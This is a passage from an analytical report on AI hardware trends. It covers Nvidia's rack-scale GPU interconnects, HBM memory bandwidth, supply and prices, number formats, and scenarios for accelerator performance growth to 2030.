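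A similar test gives weaker evidence. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the rack peaked at 12,587 tokens per second per GPU, 3.1 times the single server's peak of 4,021. But the rack reached its peak with the experts on only eight GPUs, as many as the server has. Part of the gain probably came from using other GPUs to process the prompts, which operators can also do with networked servers.

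Nvidia's comparisons don't separate the effect of the links from other improvements. According to DataCenterNews, the company claims that its Blackwell Ultra rack delivers 10 to 25 times Hopper's performance per watt, depending on the model, and attributes this to the move from 8 to 72 linked GPUs. But the chip's dense FP4 peak is 7.6 times the H100's dense FP8 peak at twice the power, so peak performance per watt rose by a factor of 3.8. That leaves a factor of 2.6 to 6.6 for links, memory and software together.

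In the April 2025 round of MLPerf, the main industry benchmark, Nvidia reported that an NVL72 rack ran the Llama 3.1 405B model up to 30 times as fast as a server with eight H200s, an H100 variant with more memory. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, which leaves a gain of 3.3 times per GPU. Moving from FP8 on the H200 to FP4 on Blackwell raises peak performance fivefold, so the new chip and format could explain the whole per-GPU gain without any contribution from linking the GPUs. Llama 3.1 has no experts to spread across GPUs, so it probably benefits less from a large group of linked GPUs than DeepSeek's model does.

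All these tests measure inference. Training also moves activations between experts, but it processes many more tokens at once, so the factor of 4.0 may not apply to it.

### Copper, light and power

Nvidia packs its GPUs tightly because electrical signals fade with distance. Dally explained that short cables can each carry 200 gigabits per second, but that over longer ones the receiver could not distinguish the bits. Doubling the rate would make the problem worse, and Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia has not managed to do so. They describe its approach as using copper where possible and optics where necessary.

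Light travels much farther through glass fibre, but the equipment at each end has to convert the signal. Pluggable converters, modules that slot into the front of a switch, would have made linking 576 Blackwell GPUs too expensive, though Nvidia did build a prototype of that size, which The Decoder identifies as Polyphe. For later systems Nvidia plans co-packaged optics, which put the converter beside the switch chip and use less power. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to use these only between racks at first, and the Rubin Ultra NVL576 to serve mainly for testing. Google and Huawei already link their racks optically, so cost and reliability are bigger obstacles than physics.

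More chips in a cabinet also need more power and cooling. *nvidia shows off rubin ultra with 600 000 watt kyber racks* (2025) gives up to 600 kilowatts for the original Kyber design, compared with about 120 for a Blackwell rack. That is five times the power for four times the dies, so putting them in one cabinet saves no electricity. Lockwood notes that Nvidia did not restate the figure when it showed a revised Kyber in 2026.

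Supplying 600 kilowatts at the 54 volts that today's racks use would require about 11,000 amperes. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt-Scale AI Factories* describes Nvidia's plan to avoid this by distributing power at 800 volts, which reduces the current to 750 amperes. Data centres need new power equipment for this, and Kyber also depends on liquid cooling.

### Is Kyber late?

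Nvidia planned to ship Rubin Ultra and its Kyber rack in the second half of 2027. On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relays the explanation that the problem is the midplane, the board that replaces the cables between GPUs and switches. Trade analyses describe it as a stack of 78 layers almost a square metre in area, with wires no more than 25 micrometres apart. Making the same connections with cables would take more than 20,000 of them.

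SemiAnalysis also claimed that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap that joined two NVL72 racks back to back, because its largest customers didn't want to run two racks as one machine. Without either system, the largest group of Rubin Ultra GPUs in 2027 would be no bigger than today's 72.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was "intact" but didn't say whether it meant the original dates. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) also reports a denial. The Taiwanese suppliers quoted in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* (Tu, 2026) expected little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap or on server supply, which would be true even if the rack were late. A week later, Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of the current Vera Rubin systems but did not address the Kyber reports, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant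 amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

The delay is unconfirmed, but Nvidia's denials are too vague to rule it out. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026) describes the company's "Kyber Galaxy", unveiled in December, as a smaller NVL72 for use in orbit, so it isn't evidence that the rack is ready.

If both the delay and the switch to two-die packages are real, the largest Rubin Ultra rack of 2027 will have 144 dies instead of 576. A forecast of 2027 performance per rack based on the March roadmap would then be four times too high. A forecast of the total computing power Nvidia sells would change much less, because the same dies could go into smaller racks.

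### How much more can links add?

Faster links can at most remove the time chips spend waiting. In the worked example, GPUs with NVLink already work 53 percent of the time, so infinitely fast links would make them no more than 57 / 30 = 1.9 times as fast, and less if software hides some of the delay. Larger groups of GPUs also have diminishing returns. DeepSeek's model ran with its experts on at most 32 of the rack's 72 GPUs, so a rack of 144 would probably help it little. Models with more experts could benefit more.

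The move from 8 to 72 GPUs increased performance by up to two doublings for the best-suited workloads. At constant precision, Nvidia's chips take three to five years to improve that much. But the evidence suggests this is a one-time gain, with perhaps one more doubling left for models too large for current racks. After that, faster links will mainly keep communication from becoming a bottleneck as the chips improve.

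The number of chips in a rack can keep growing for longer, but this adds computing power only if Nvidia also makes more chips. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that the company produces over 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or at least 72,000 GPUs. If each rack held 144 GPUs, those 72,000 would fill 500 racks with twice the peak performance each, and their total performance would be the same.

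## What happens to memory bandwidth once weights stop shrinking?

Even in a large rack, chips must read the weights for every token, so single-user decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chips can read per second. Narrower formats sped up decoding by shrinking the weights. If formats stay at four bits, further speedups must come from faster memory or from reading fewer weights per token.

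### The ceiling for one user

If a chip spent all its time reading weights, its output for one user would be

tokens per second = bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Take 100 billion of them on a chip that reads 8 terabytes (TB) per second, about Blackwell's rate. BF16 takes two bytes per parameter and NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits, or 0.5625 bytes:

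8 trillion / (100 billion × 2) = 40 tokens per second

8 trillion / (100 billion × 0.5625) ≈ 142 tokens per second

Once bytes per parameter are fixed, only more bandwidth or fewer active parameters can raise the ceiling on tokens per second. Nvidia rates Rubin's memory at 22 TB per second, which would allow 391 tokens per second. If a rack splits the weights over several chips, the chips' bandwidths add up, but communication between them takes some of the time.

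Real programs can fall well short of the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed single-user decode for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs. The L4 used about 81 percent of its 0.3 TB per second of bandwidth, but the H100 used only 27 percent of its 3.35 TB per second. The H100 was therefore only about 3.7 times as fast as the L4, despite having 11 times the bandwidth. Reading the weights of a model this small should take an H100 about 5 milliseconds per token, so delays unrelated to bandwidth probably made up most of the remaining time. Larger models should come closer to the ceiling because the chip spends more of its time reading weights.

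### Serving many users at once

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it reads from memory. The roofline model uses it to work out whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck:

operations per second = the smaller of (peak performance) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, throughput rises with the number of operations per byte, then levels off at the chip's peak compute rate. In single-user decode, each weight takes up 0.5625 bytes and is used in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations, so the chip performs 3.6 operations per byte. At 8 TB per second, that is 28 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 percent of Blackwell's FP4 peak.

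The chip reads the weights once for a whole batch of users, so arithmetic intensity rises in proportion to the number of users. With enough users, the program reaches the chip's peak compute rate. The last column below shows how many users that takes, ignoring cached attention data.

| Chip and format | Dense peak (petaFLOPS) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte at the roof | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
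| H100, BF16 | 0.99 | 3.35 | 296 | 296 |
| H100, FP8 | 1.98 | 3.35 | 591 | 296 |
| B200, BF16 | 2.5 | 8 | 313 | 313 |
| B200, NVFP4 | 10 | 8 | 1,250 | 352 |
| B300, NVFP4 | 15 | 8 | 1,875 | 527 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35 | 22 | 1,591 | 447 |

Halving the number format's width hardly changes the number of users needed to keep an accelerator busy, because it doubles both peak arithmetic throughput and the number of weights per byte. But the B300 has 1.5 times the B200's FP4 peak with the same bandwidth, so it needs 1.5 times as many users. If formats stay at four bits and arithmetic throughput keeps growing faster than bandwidth, the number of users needed will keep rising.

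Chips process the tokens of a prompt all at once, so a single user's prompt of a few thousand tokens is enough to reach the chip's arithmetic limit. Training also processes many tokens together. For both, extra FP4 throughput remains useful even if memory bandwidth doesn't improve.

### Cached attention data

Batching works less well in long conversations because, for each new token, the chip also reads the cached attention data for the earlier ones, and every user has a separate cache. *Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2025 Nvidia study by Davies, Crago and colleagues, calculated that one user's cache for Llama 3.1 405B takes up 15.75 gigabytes (GB) with a context of 64,000 tokens. For 32 users, the caches take up 504 GB of the 881 GB the whole system needs, which leaves about 377 GB for the weights.

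The table applies these figures to eight Blackwell chips with a combined 64 TB per second, ignoring communication.

| Users | Weights read per step (GB) | Caches read per step (GB) | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 377 | 16 | 163 | 163 |
| 32 | 377 | 504 | 73 | 2,300 |
| 64 | 377 | 1,008 | 46 | 3,000 |

Total throughput can't exceed 64 TB / 15.75 GB, or about 4,100 tokens per second, however many users the operator adds. Davies and colleagues put the model's arithmetic intensity with 32 users at about 42 operations per byte. At that intensity, their baseline chip, with 4 TB per second of memory bandwidth and a peak of 2.25 petaFLOPS, could use only 7 percent of its peak arithmetic throughput.

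Narrower weights also help less in this situation. Storing them in NVFP4 instead of eight bits would make decode about 1.7 times as fast for one user but only 1.2 times as fast for 32, because the caches stay the same size. Storing weights below four bits would also help less with 32 users than with one, for the same reason.

Model design can also shrink the caches. For contexts of 128,000 tokens, the study's totals imply roughly 4 GB per user for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its attention data, compared with about 31 GB for Llama. That sevenfold difference is larger than the 3.6-fold saving from replacing BF16 with NVFP4.

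### How much growth came from narrower formats

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew 22.6 percent a year across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, doubling every 3.4 years, while memory capacity doubled every 3.3 years. For the best GPU of each year, bandwidth grew 29.6 percent a year and doubled every 2.7 years. Dense 16-bit performance doubled in about half the time bandwidth did in both groups, so operations per byte of bandwidth rose by 30 to 33 percent a year.

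The bandwidth trend includes a jump that Nvidia can't repeat. In 2016 it began to replace graphics memory with HBM, and its highest memory bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 GB per second in one generation. Since then, the bandwidth of GPUs with HBM has grown 26.8 percent a year.

Bandwidth per dollar has improved much more slowly, rising only 5.6 percent a year in the best GPUs. At that rate, it would take almost 13 years to double.

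For a given model, the decode ceiling depends on how many parameters a chip can read per second. Between 2012 and 2024, the narrowest floating-point format went from 32 bits to NVFP4's 4.5, a factor of 7.1. At the MIT study's growth rates, bandwidth rises by a factor of 11.5 to 22 in twelve years. On a logarithmic scale, the formats' share is

log 7.1 / (log 7.1 + log 22) ≈ 39%

for the best GPUs and 45 percent for the whole range. Individual chips give similar results. From the P100's 732 GB per second and 16-bit numbers to the B200, the share is 35 percent, and from the H100 in FP8 to the B200 in NVFP4 it is 40 percent.

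The number of parameters read per second doubled every 1.6 to 1.9 years as bandwidth grew and formats narrowed. If formats stop narrowing, it would double every 2.7 to 3.4 years from bandwidth growth alone. A forecast that assumed the earlier rate would be too high by a factor of about 2.7 after six years.

But bandwidth has grown faster than the trend in recent chips. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, it rose 6.6-fold, doubling every 1.5 years. Rubin's 2.8-fold gain over Blackwell came without a narrower format. If memory makers could keep up that pace, bandwidth alone would more than replace the gains that used to come from narrower formats.

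### HBM4 and its successors

An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies that exchanges data with the processor through many parallel connections, or pins. Its bandwidth is the number of pins times the speed of each. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give the maximum for each generation:

| Generation | Year | Pins | Gigabits/s per pin | GB/s per stack |
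|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |

Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in 13 years, doubling every 3.3 years. Bandwidth per GPU grew faster, partly because the number of stacks increased from four on the V100 to eight on Blackwell. More stacks need a larger package because they sit along the edges of the compute dies.

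Eight HBM4 stacks at the speed in the table would give Rubin 16.4 TB per second. Its pins have to run a third faster, at about 10.7 gigabits per second, to reach 22 TB per second. Nvidia originally announced only 13 TB per second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, so a forecast based on its first roadmap would have been far too low.

HBM4E, the next version, should increase bandwidth further. Wccftech reports that SK Hynix, a leading maker of HBM, has sampled stacks with 48 GB and 16 gigabits per second per pin. If each stack still has 2,048 pins, it would carry 4.1 TB per second, and eight stacks would carry 33 TB per second, 1.5 times Rubin's bandwidth. That would raise the ceiling in the worked example from 391 to about 580 tokens per second. TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026) describes a Rubin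 Ultra system with 1 TB of HBM4E, which implies at least 16 stacks, but it predates reports that Nvidia had gone back to two dies per package.

Nvidia has given no bandwidth for Feynman's custom HBM, and the term could refer to several designs. Ma and Patterson write that putting computing circuits into the bottom die of an HBM stack cuts power by a factor of 2 to 3 but leaves bandwidth unchanged. Stacking memory directly on the processor, with a wider connection between them, would raise bandwidth too, but it makes cooling harder. To limit the heat, they suggest running the processor slowly, which would barely slow decode because most of the arithmetic units are idle during it.

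They also recommend high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the flash memory used in solid-state drives. One stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, but would read no faster and use up to twice the power. It could let larger models fit on fewer chips, but it wouldn't raise the maximum speed of a model that already fits. It also wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights better than caches.

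Faster memory eventually leaves communication as the bottleneck. Davies and colleagues calculated that 128 chips with HBM3E could produce about 750 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 405B. Designs with about four times the bandwidth or more would reach 1,500 to 2,800. In their model, the chips exchange results three times in each of the network's 126 layers, and each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds in a group this large:

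3 × 126 × 1.5 µs ≈ 0.57 milliseconds per token

Even with infinitely fast memory, the system could then generate no more than about 1,800 tokens per second unless the exchanges were quicker. In his *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said Blackwell reaches around 250 tokens per second per user and Nvidia hopes for 2,500 or 5,000. He named memory bandwidth and communication delays as obstacles.

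### Keeping the weights on the chip

On-die SRAM is much faster than HBM but holds far less. Groq built its chips around SRAM, and Nvidia now sells them in the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256. Each chip has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB per second.

| | Groq 3 LPX rack (SRAM) | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack (HBM4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 | 72 |
| Capacity | 0.128 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Bandwidth | 40,000 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |

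The LPX rack has 25 times the memory bandwidth of the Rubin rack but less than a hundredth of the memory capacity. The LPX rack's entire SRAM holds less than half as much as the HBM of one Rubin GPU.

With 8-bit weights, the 100-billion-parameter example would fill the SRAM of 200 chips. If each chip held a few consecutive layers, a token would pass through them one after another and only one chip would be reading at a time. The ceiling would be 150 TB/s divided by 100 GB per token, or 1,500 tokens per second, compared with 220 for a single Rubin GPU at the same width. Splitting each layer over several chips could raise that ceiling.

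An early measurement supports the claim of high speed. StorageReview shows a chart by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which the LPX produces 3,401 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, with a 100,000-token context. That is about four times as fast as the nearest competitor.

A larger model, with a trillion parameters at eight bits, would fill eight LPX racks before counting any caches. Nvidia therefore pairs the LPX with Rubin GPUs, which store the caches and handle attention while the Groq chips run the experts. The two exchange activations for every token. Nvidia claims up to 35 times the output per megawatt of a Blackwell rack at 400 tokens per second per user. Any comparison at a speed the Blackwell rack can barely reach would produce a large ratio, so the figure is a poor guide to the gains for slower, cheaper services.

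Davies and colleagues found that systems using DRAM, the kind of memory in HBM, produce more total output per dollar and per watt than those using SRAM. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) argues that in decode, a watt used for memory bandwidth produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic. The two findings are compatible because SRAM's advantage is greatest with few users, while DRAM has room for the caches of many. SRAM's capacity will also grow slowly because its cells have almost stopped shrinking.

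### Reading fewer weights per token

Mixture-of-experts models raise the ceiling by using only some of their parameters for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth, so its single-user ceiling is ten times that of a dense model of the same size. If the model stayed as good, using a twentieth instead would double the ceiling, as would halving the bits per weight.

The advantage shrinks when several users share the system, because they need different experts. Suppose that a layer has 256 experts, that each token uses eight and that the choices are random. The share of experts the system has to read for B tokens is

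1 − (1 − 8/256)^B

which gives 3 percent for one token, 22 percent for eight, 64 percent for 32 and 98 percent for 128. At 32 users, the system reads 20 times as many expert weights as for one, so sharing saves little. Each expert also gets only one thirty-second of the tokens on average. Keeping the arithmetic units busy therefore takes about 32 times as many users as with a dense model, spread over all the chips that hold the experts.

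Speculative decoding produces several tokens for each reading of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a prompt. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If each of k guesses is right with probability p, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

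With four guesses and p = 0.8, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. If the draft model is 2 percent of the size of the large one, running it four times adds 8 percent to the data read, so the net gain is 3.4 / 1.08 ≈ 3.1. This raises the worked example from 142 tokens per second to about 440.

The method relies on idle arithmetic units, so it gains little once a large batch keeps them busy. It can also work badly with mixtures of experts. Checking four guesses and producing the next token means processing five tokens. By the formula above, these need 4.7 times as many experts as one token, while output rises only 3.4-fold. The result should be better than this, because neighbouring tokens may share experts and all five use the same attention weights. With a moderate number of users, the system reads most of the experts anyway, so speculation becomes worthwhile again.

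Developers already use both techniques, so current speeds include their gains so far. Further gains depend on how sparse models can become and how well small models can predict the output of large ones, and neither follows a hardware trend.

### Supply and prices in late 2026

Memory makers can't produce enough HBM for the chips already planned. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM4 it can make in 2027 and expects shortages to last into 2028. SK Hynix expects them to last until 2030 and puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply. Samsung plans to start mass-producing HBM4E in the first half of 2027, but warns that the new generations need larger dies with more metal layers, which reduces the number of stacks its factories can make.

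Prices have risen accordingly. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint, which put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, up 369 percent from a year earlier, although shipments rose only about 4 percent. The average price was $1.90 per gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents in the past, and HBM4 was heading towards $4. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) gives about $1.50 for Samsung's current HBM3E. It also cites the research firm TrendForce, which forecasts that average HBM prices will rise 121 percent in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to newer generations.

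At those prices, the 192 GB of HBM3E on a B200 would cost about $2,300 and Rubin's 288 GB of HBM4 about $9,200. Memory would cost four times as much for 2.8 times the bandwidth, so each TB per second would cost 45 percent more. HBM was getting more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson found that its price per unit of bandwidth rose 35 percent from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper.

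Observers disagree about how long prices will keep rising. The chairman of Transcend, a maker of memory products, told reporters that he expected prices to level off, but TrendForce predicted in November that increases would speed up in early 2027. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast a fourth-quarter rise of 15 to 20 percent for all DRAM, including HBM.

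The HBM shortage limits memory capacity as well as bandwidth, and if number formats stop shrinking, developers could no longer ease it by storing each weight in fewer bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that HBM supply and packaging have already held back accelerator production several times.

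## How do hardware roadmaps look without format gains?

Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's progress from 2012 to 2024 can be used to estimate how fast chips would improve if some sources of growth ran out. A source that multiplied performance by F over the twelve years contributed F^(1/12) a year on average. All five factors together come to 4,800:

4,800^(1/12) ≈ 2.03

so headline performance roughly doubled every year. Dividing out the factor of 32 that Dally credits to formats leaves

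(4,800 / 32)^(1/12) = 150^(1/12) ≈ 1.52

The table continues the subtraction.

| Sources of growth | Twelve-year factor | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4,800 | 2.03× | 1.0 |
| Without formats, if they supplied 8× | 600 | 1.70× | 1.3 |
| Without formats, if they supplied 32× | 150 | 1.52× | 1.7 |
| Without complex instructions as well | 12 | 1.23× | 3.3 |
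| Without sparsity as well | 6 | 1.16× | 4.6 |
| Process technology alone | 3 | 1.10× | 7.6 |

The 8× row includes only the reduction in bits. The remaining factor of 4 counts as a gain from the redesign that came with narrower formats, so the last three rows are the same under either accounting.

These rates assume that the sources of gain are independent and that each grew steadily, but neither assumption is quite true. Most of the gain from complex instructions came with the first tensor cores in 2017, and the average of 23 percent a year spreads that jump over the whole period. The rates describe past gains, and a source can run out long before its average rate suggests.

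Gains from narrower formats did not come steadily either. Formats halved in width three times in twelve years, or once every four years on average, and Nvidia released new chips more often than that. Only three of the seven steps between chips in Dally's series brought a narrower format. A forecast that assumes a halving with every two-year generation would need five halvings in a decade, which would shrink FP4 from four bits to an eighth of a bit.

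### The roadmaps at constant precision

The table below gives peak performance in petaFLOPS per package. The headline figures for Nvidia's chips include the speedup from sparsity, as Dally's series does from 2020 on. A dash marks an omitted figure, which the maker may have published.

| Chip | Date | Headline | Dense FP4 | Dense FP8 | Dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4 (FP8) | Not supported | 2 | 0.99 |
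| Nvidia B200, GB200 version | 2024 | 20 (FP4) | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 20 (FP4) | 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 50 (FP4) | 35 | 17.5 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, original design | Planned for 2027 | 100 (FP4), unconfirmed | – | – | – |
| Nvidia Feynman | Planned for 2028 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 4.6 (FP8) | – | 4.6 | – |
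| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | – | – | – | 0.78 |

Nvidia's current specifications for Rubin label its 50 petaFLOPS of FP4 for inference as sparse and its 35 petaFLOPS of FP4 for training as dense. An earlier Nvidia technical post attributed the 50 petaFLOPS to "adaptive compression" in hardware and compared it with Blackwell's dense figure of 10 petaFLOPS, for a fivefold gain. The gain is 2.5-fold if both figures are sparse and 3.5-fold if both are dense.

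Sparsity also adds less to FP4 throughput than it used to. It doubles the B200's rate but raises the B300's by only a third, from 15 to 20 petaFLOPS according to Nvidia, and Rubin's by 43 percent. The B300's headline rate, which includes sparsity, is therefore no higher than the B200's, although its dense rate is 1.5 times as high.

Comparison tables can mix number formats even within a row labelled with only one. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* lists FP4 rates of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 and 10,000 trillion for the GB200's chips. The first figure is the H100's FP8 rate, so the fivefold gain includes a halving of the bit width.

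Nvidia has also lowered Rubin's memory bandwidth. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that per-pin memory speed fell from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second, and Nvidia's specifications now list 19.2 TB per second for each GPU instead of 22. This reduces Rubin's bandwidth gain over Blackwell from 2.8-fold to 2.4-fold and lowers the single-user ceiling for the model with 100 billion active parameters from 391 to 341 tokens per second.

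### Plans for 2027 and 2028

Sun (2025), a comparison of Nvidia's systems on a personal website, gives the figure for Rubin Ultra with a question mark after it. The figure is twice Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS, for twice as many dies, so even the original design offered no gain per die. If Nvidia has gone back to two dies, as several outlets report, a Rubin Ultra package may be no faster than a Rubin one.

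*NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相* (大原, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. 大原 cites several unnamed sources who say Nvidia built the four-die chip but could not get it to work. The interposer warped in several directions, and dies and wiring came loose. A second round of prototypes also failed. He believes Nvidia now plans to use the Rubin Ultra name for a different configuration.

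Rubin Ultra may even have less memory than Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relays a report by The Information that Nvidia has tested versions with 192 and 256 GB, compared with 288 GB for Rubin and the 1 TB announced for Rubin Ultra. It isn't clear which version Nvidia will sell, but a forecast based on the announced chip now looks too high in both arithmetic and memory.

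Nvidia has not announced Feynman's peak performance, but its March 2026 roadmap contains a hint about formats. According to Tom's Hardware, the Groq chips planned for 2027 will gain support for NVFP4, and their 2028 successors, which accompany Feynman, will also support it. Nvidia evidently expects four-bit models to remain common. That doesn't rule out a narrower format on Feynman itself, because new chips usually keep support for older formats.

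The other makers' roadmaps are harder to compare because we can't calculate a growth rate from one chip each. Google's figure for a full Ironwood pod works out to 4.6 petaFLOPS per chip in FP8, slightly below Blackwell's 5. AMD's MI455X competes with Rubin partly on memory, with 432 GB and 23.3 TB per second, according to Hardwareluxx.

A chipmaker that adopts FP4 later than Nvidia still gets the one-time doubling in performance when it does. If number formats stop shrinking at four bits, the industry's average performance could therefore keep rising faster than that of the leading chips for a few years.

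### Has growth slowed since FP4 arrived?

Blackwell and Rubin share their narrowest number format, so comparing them is an early test of how much performance grows without format gains, though the result depends on how performance is measured.

| Measure | H100 to B200 (2022–2024) | B200 to Rubin (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, with sparsity | 5.0× | 2.5× |
| Dense, narrowest format | 5.1× | 3.5× |
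| Dense FP8 | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Dense 16-bit | 2.5× | 1.6× |

Headline growth has halved, as expected when the bit width no longer halves. It is now 2.5^(1/2) ≈ 1.58 times a year, between the rates of 1.52 and 1.70 that Dally's factors give without format gains. The match may be a coincidence, because the sources of growth have changed. Rubin gained nothing from additional compute dies, and its sparsity adds less than Blackwell's did.

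At a constant eight bits, growth sped up. The first step also included a second die, so the improvement in throughput per die was even more marked, at 1.3-fold for the first step and 3.5-fold for the second. Part of the explanation lies in how Nvidia uses its transistors. The H100 has 80 billion of them, both Blackwell chips have 208 billion and Rubin has 336 billion. Dividing dense performance by those counts gives the following rates, in trillions of operations per second per billion transistors:

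| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 12 | 25 | – |
| B200 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| B300 | 12 | 24 | 72 |
| Rubin | 12 | 52 | 104 |

Throughput per transistor in 16-bit arithmetic has not changed since 2022. All the growth in 16-bit throughput came from fitting more transistors into the package, through finer processes and a second die. FP4 throughput per transistor has more than doubled within two years, probably in large part because chip designers shifted silicon away from 16-bit arithmetic.

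Throughput has fallen for eight-bit integers, as it has for 64-bit numbers. Nvidia rates a GB200 rack at 720 quadrillion eight-bit integer operations per second and the later GB300 rack at 24 quadrillion. That is a 30-fold drop, or 15-fold if only the first figure counts sparsity, which doubles the rating.

Nvidia's own comparisons of training speed show no slowdown. It claimed that GB200 systems would train large language models four times as fast as the same number of H100s, and it now projects that Rubin will train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200. The peak FP8 rate rose only 2.5-fold from H100 to GB200, so the claimed fourfold gain also relied on faster links and other improvements. Nvidia chose the models and cluster sizes for both comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the peak rates.

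The evidence so far is against an abrupt slowdown. But it covers only one generation, and part of Rubin's gain came from shifting silicon, which Nvidia can't do indefinitely. The 2027 update also seems likely to add little.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The annual rates can be extended four years, from Rubin in 2026 to 2030. That is a third of the twelve years that Dally's factors cover, so each source of gains contributes the cube root of its factor.

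In the first scenario, one more halving arrives and the other sources keep their past pace. One halving in four years is exactly the average of the past, so this amounts to continuing the old trend:

4,800^(1/3) ≈ 17

In the second scenario, number formats do not halve again, but the other sources of growth continue at their past pace. Performance grows 150^(1/3) ≈ 5.3-fold if smaller formats accounted for a factor of 32 in past growth, and 600^(1/3) ≈ 8.4-fold if they accounted for a factor of 8.

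In the third, no halving arrives and instructions and sparsity have nothing more to give. Only process technology and die area are left:

(3 × 2)^(1/3) ≈ 1.8

| Scenario | Gain by 2028 | Gain by 2030 | Headline in 2030 (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more halving, other sources as before | 4.1× | 17× | 840 |
| No halving, other sources as before | 2.3–2.9× | 5.3–8.4× | 270–420 |
| No halving, instructions and sparsity spent | 1.3× | 1.8× | 90 |

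If Dally's factor of 32 is right, each past halving accounts for a factor of 3.2, which makes the first scenario's estimate for the next halving generous. If the next halving only doubles peak performance, as the step to FP4 did, the gain by 2030 is about 11-fold (2 × 5.3).

Both of the faster scenarios also require a larger gain from complex instructions than is possible. At the past pace, instructions would have to contribute a 12.5^(1/3) ≈ 2.3-fold gain by 2030, but the remaining overhead of 11 percent allows a 1.12-fold gain at most. The missing factor of 2 would have to come from something else. This is possible, since Rubin's FP4 throughput per transistor rose by about that much in two years. Whether Nvidia can repeat this depends on how much more silicon it can take from other uses and on whether it can find an improvement that isn't yet on any roadmap.

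The third scenario is sensitive to the number of dies. It assumes that total die area doubles over twelve years, which means it grows 1.26-fold in four, but a package can only hold a whole number of dies. If the 2030 chip still has two dies of the present size, process technology alone makes it 1.4 times as fast as Rubin. With four dies it would be 2.9 times as fast, but it would cost more and use more power.

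In a fourth scenario, formats shrink to two bits, but instructions and sparsity provide no further gains. Peak performance then rises by 2 × 1.8 = 3.6-fold, less than in the second scenario, where formats stay at four bits. By this estimate, a forecast for 2030 depends more on whether designers find another improvement as large as the tensor core than on whether they introduce a two-bit format.

All these multiples are per package. Nvidia's specifications put 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its supporting equipment. If packages in 2030 need twice as much power, the same site will hold half as many. Its total peak performance would then rise 8-fold in the first scenario and fall by about 10 percent in the third.

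### Dally's doubling every generation

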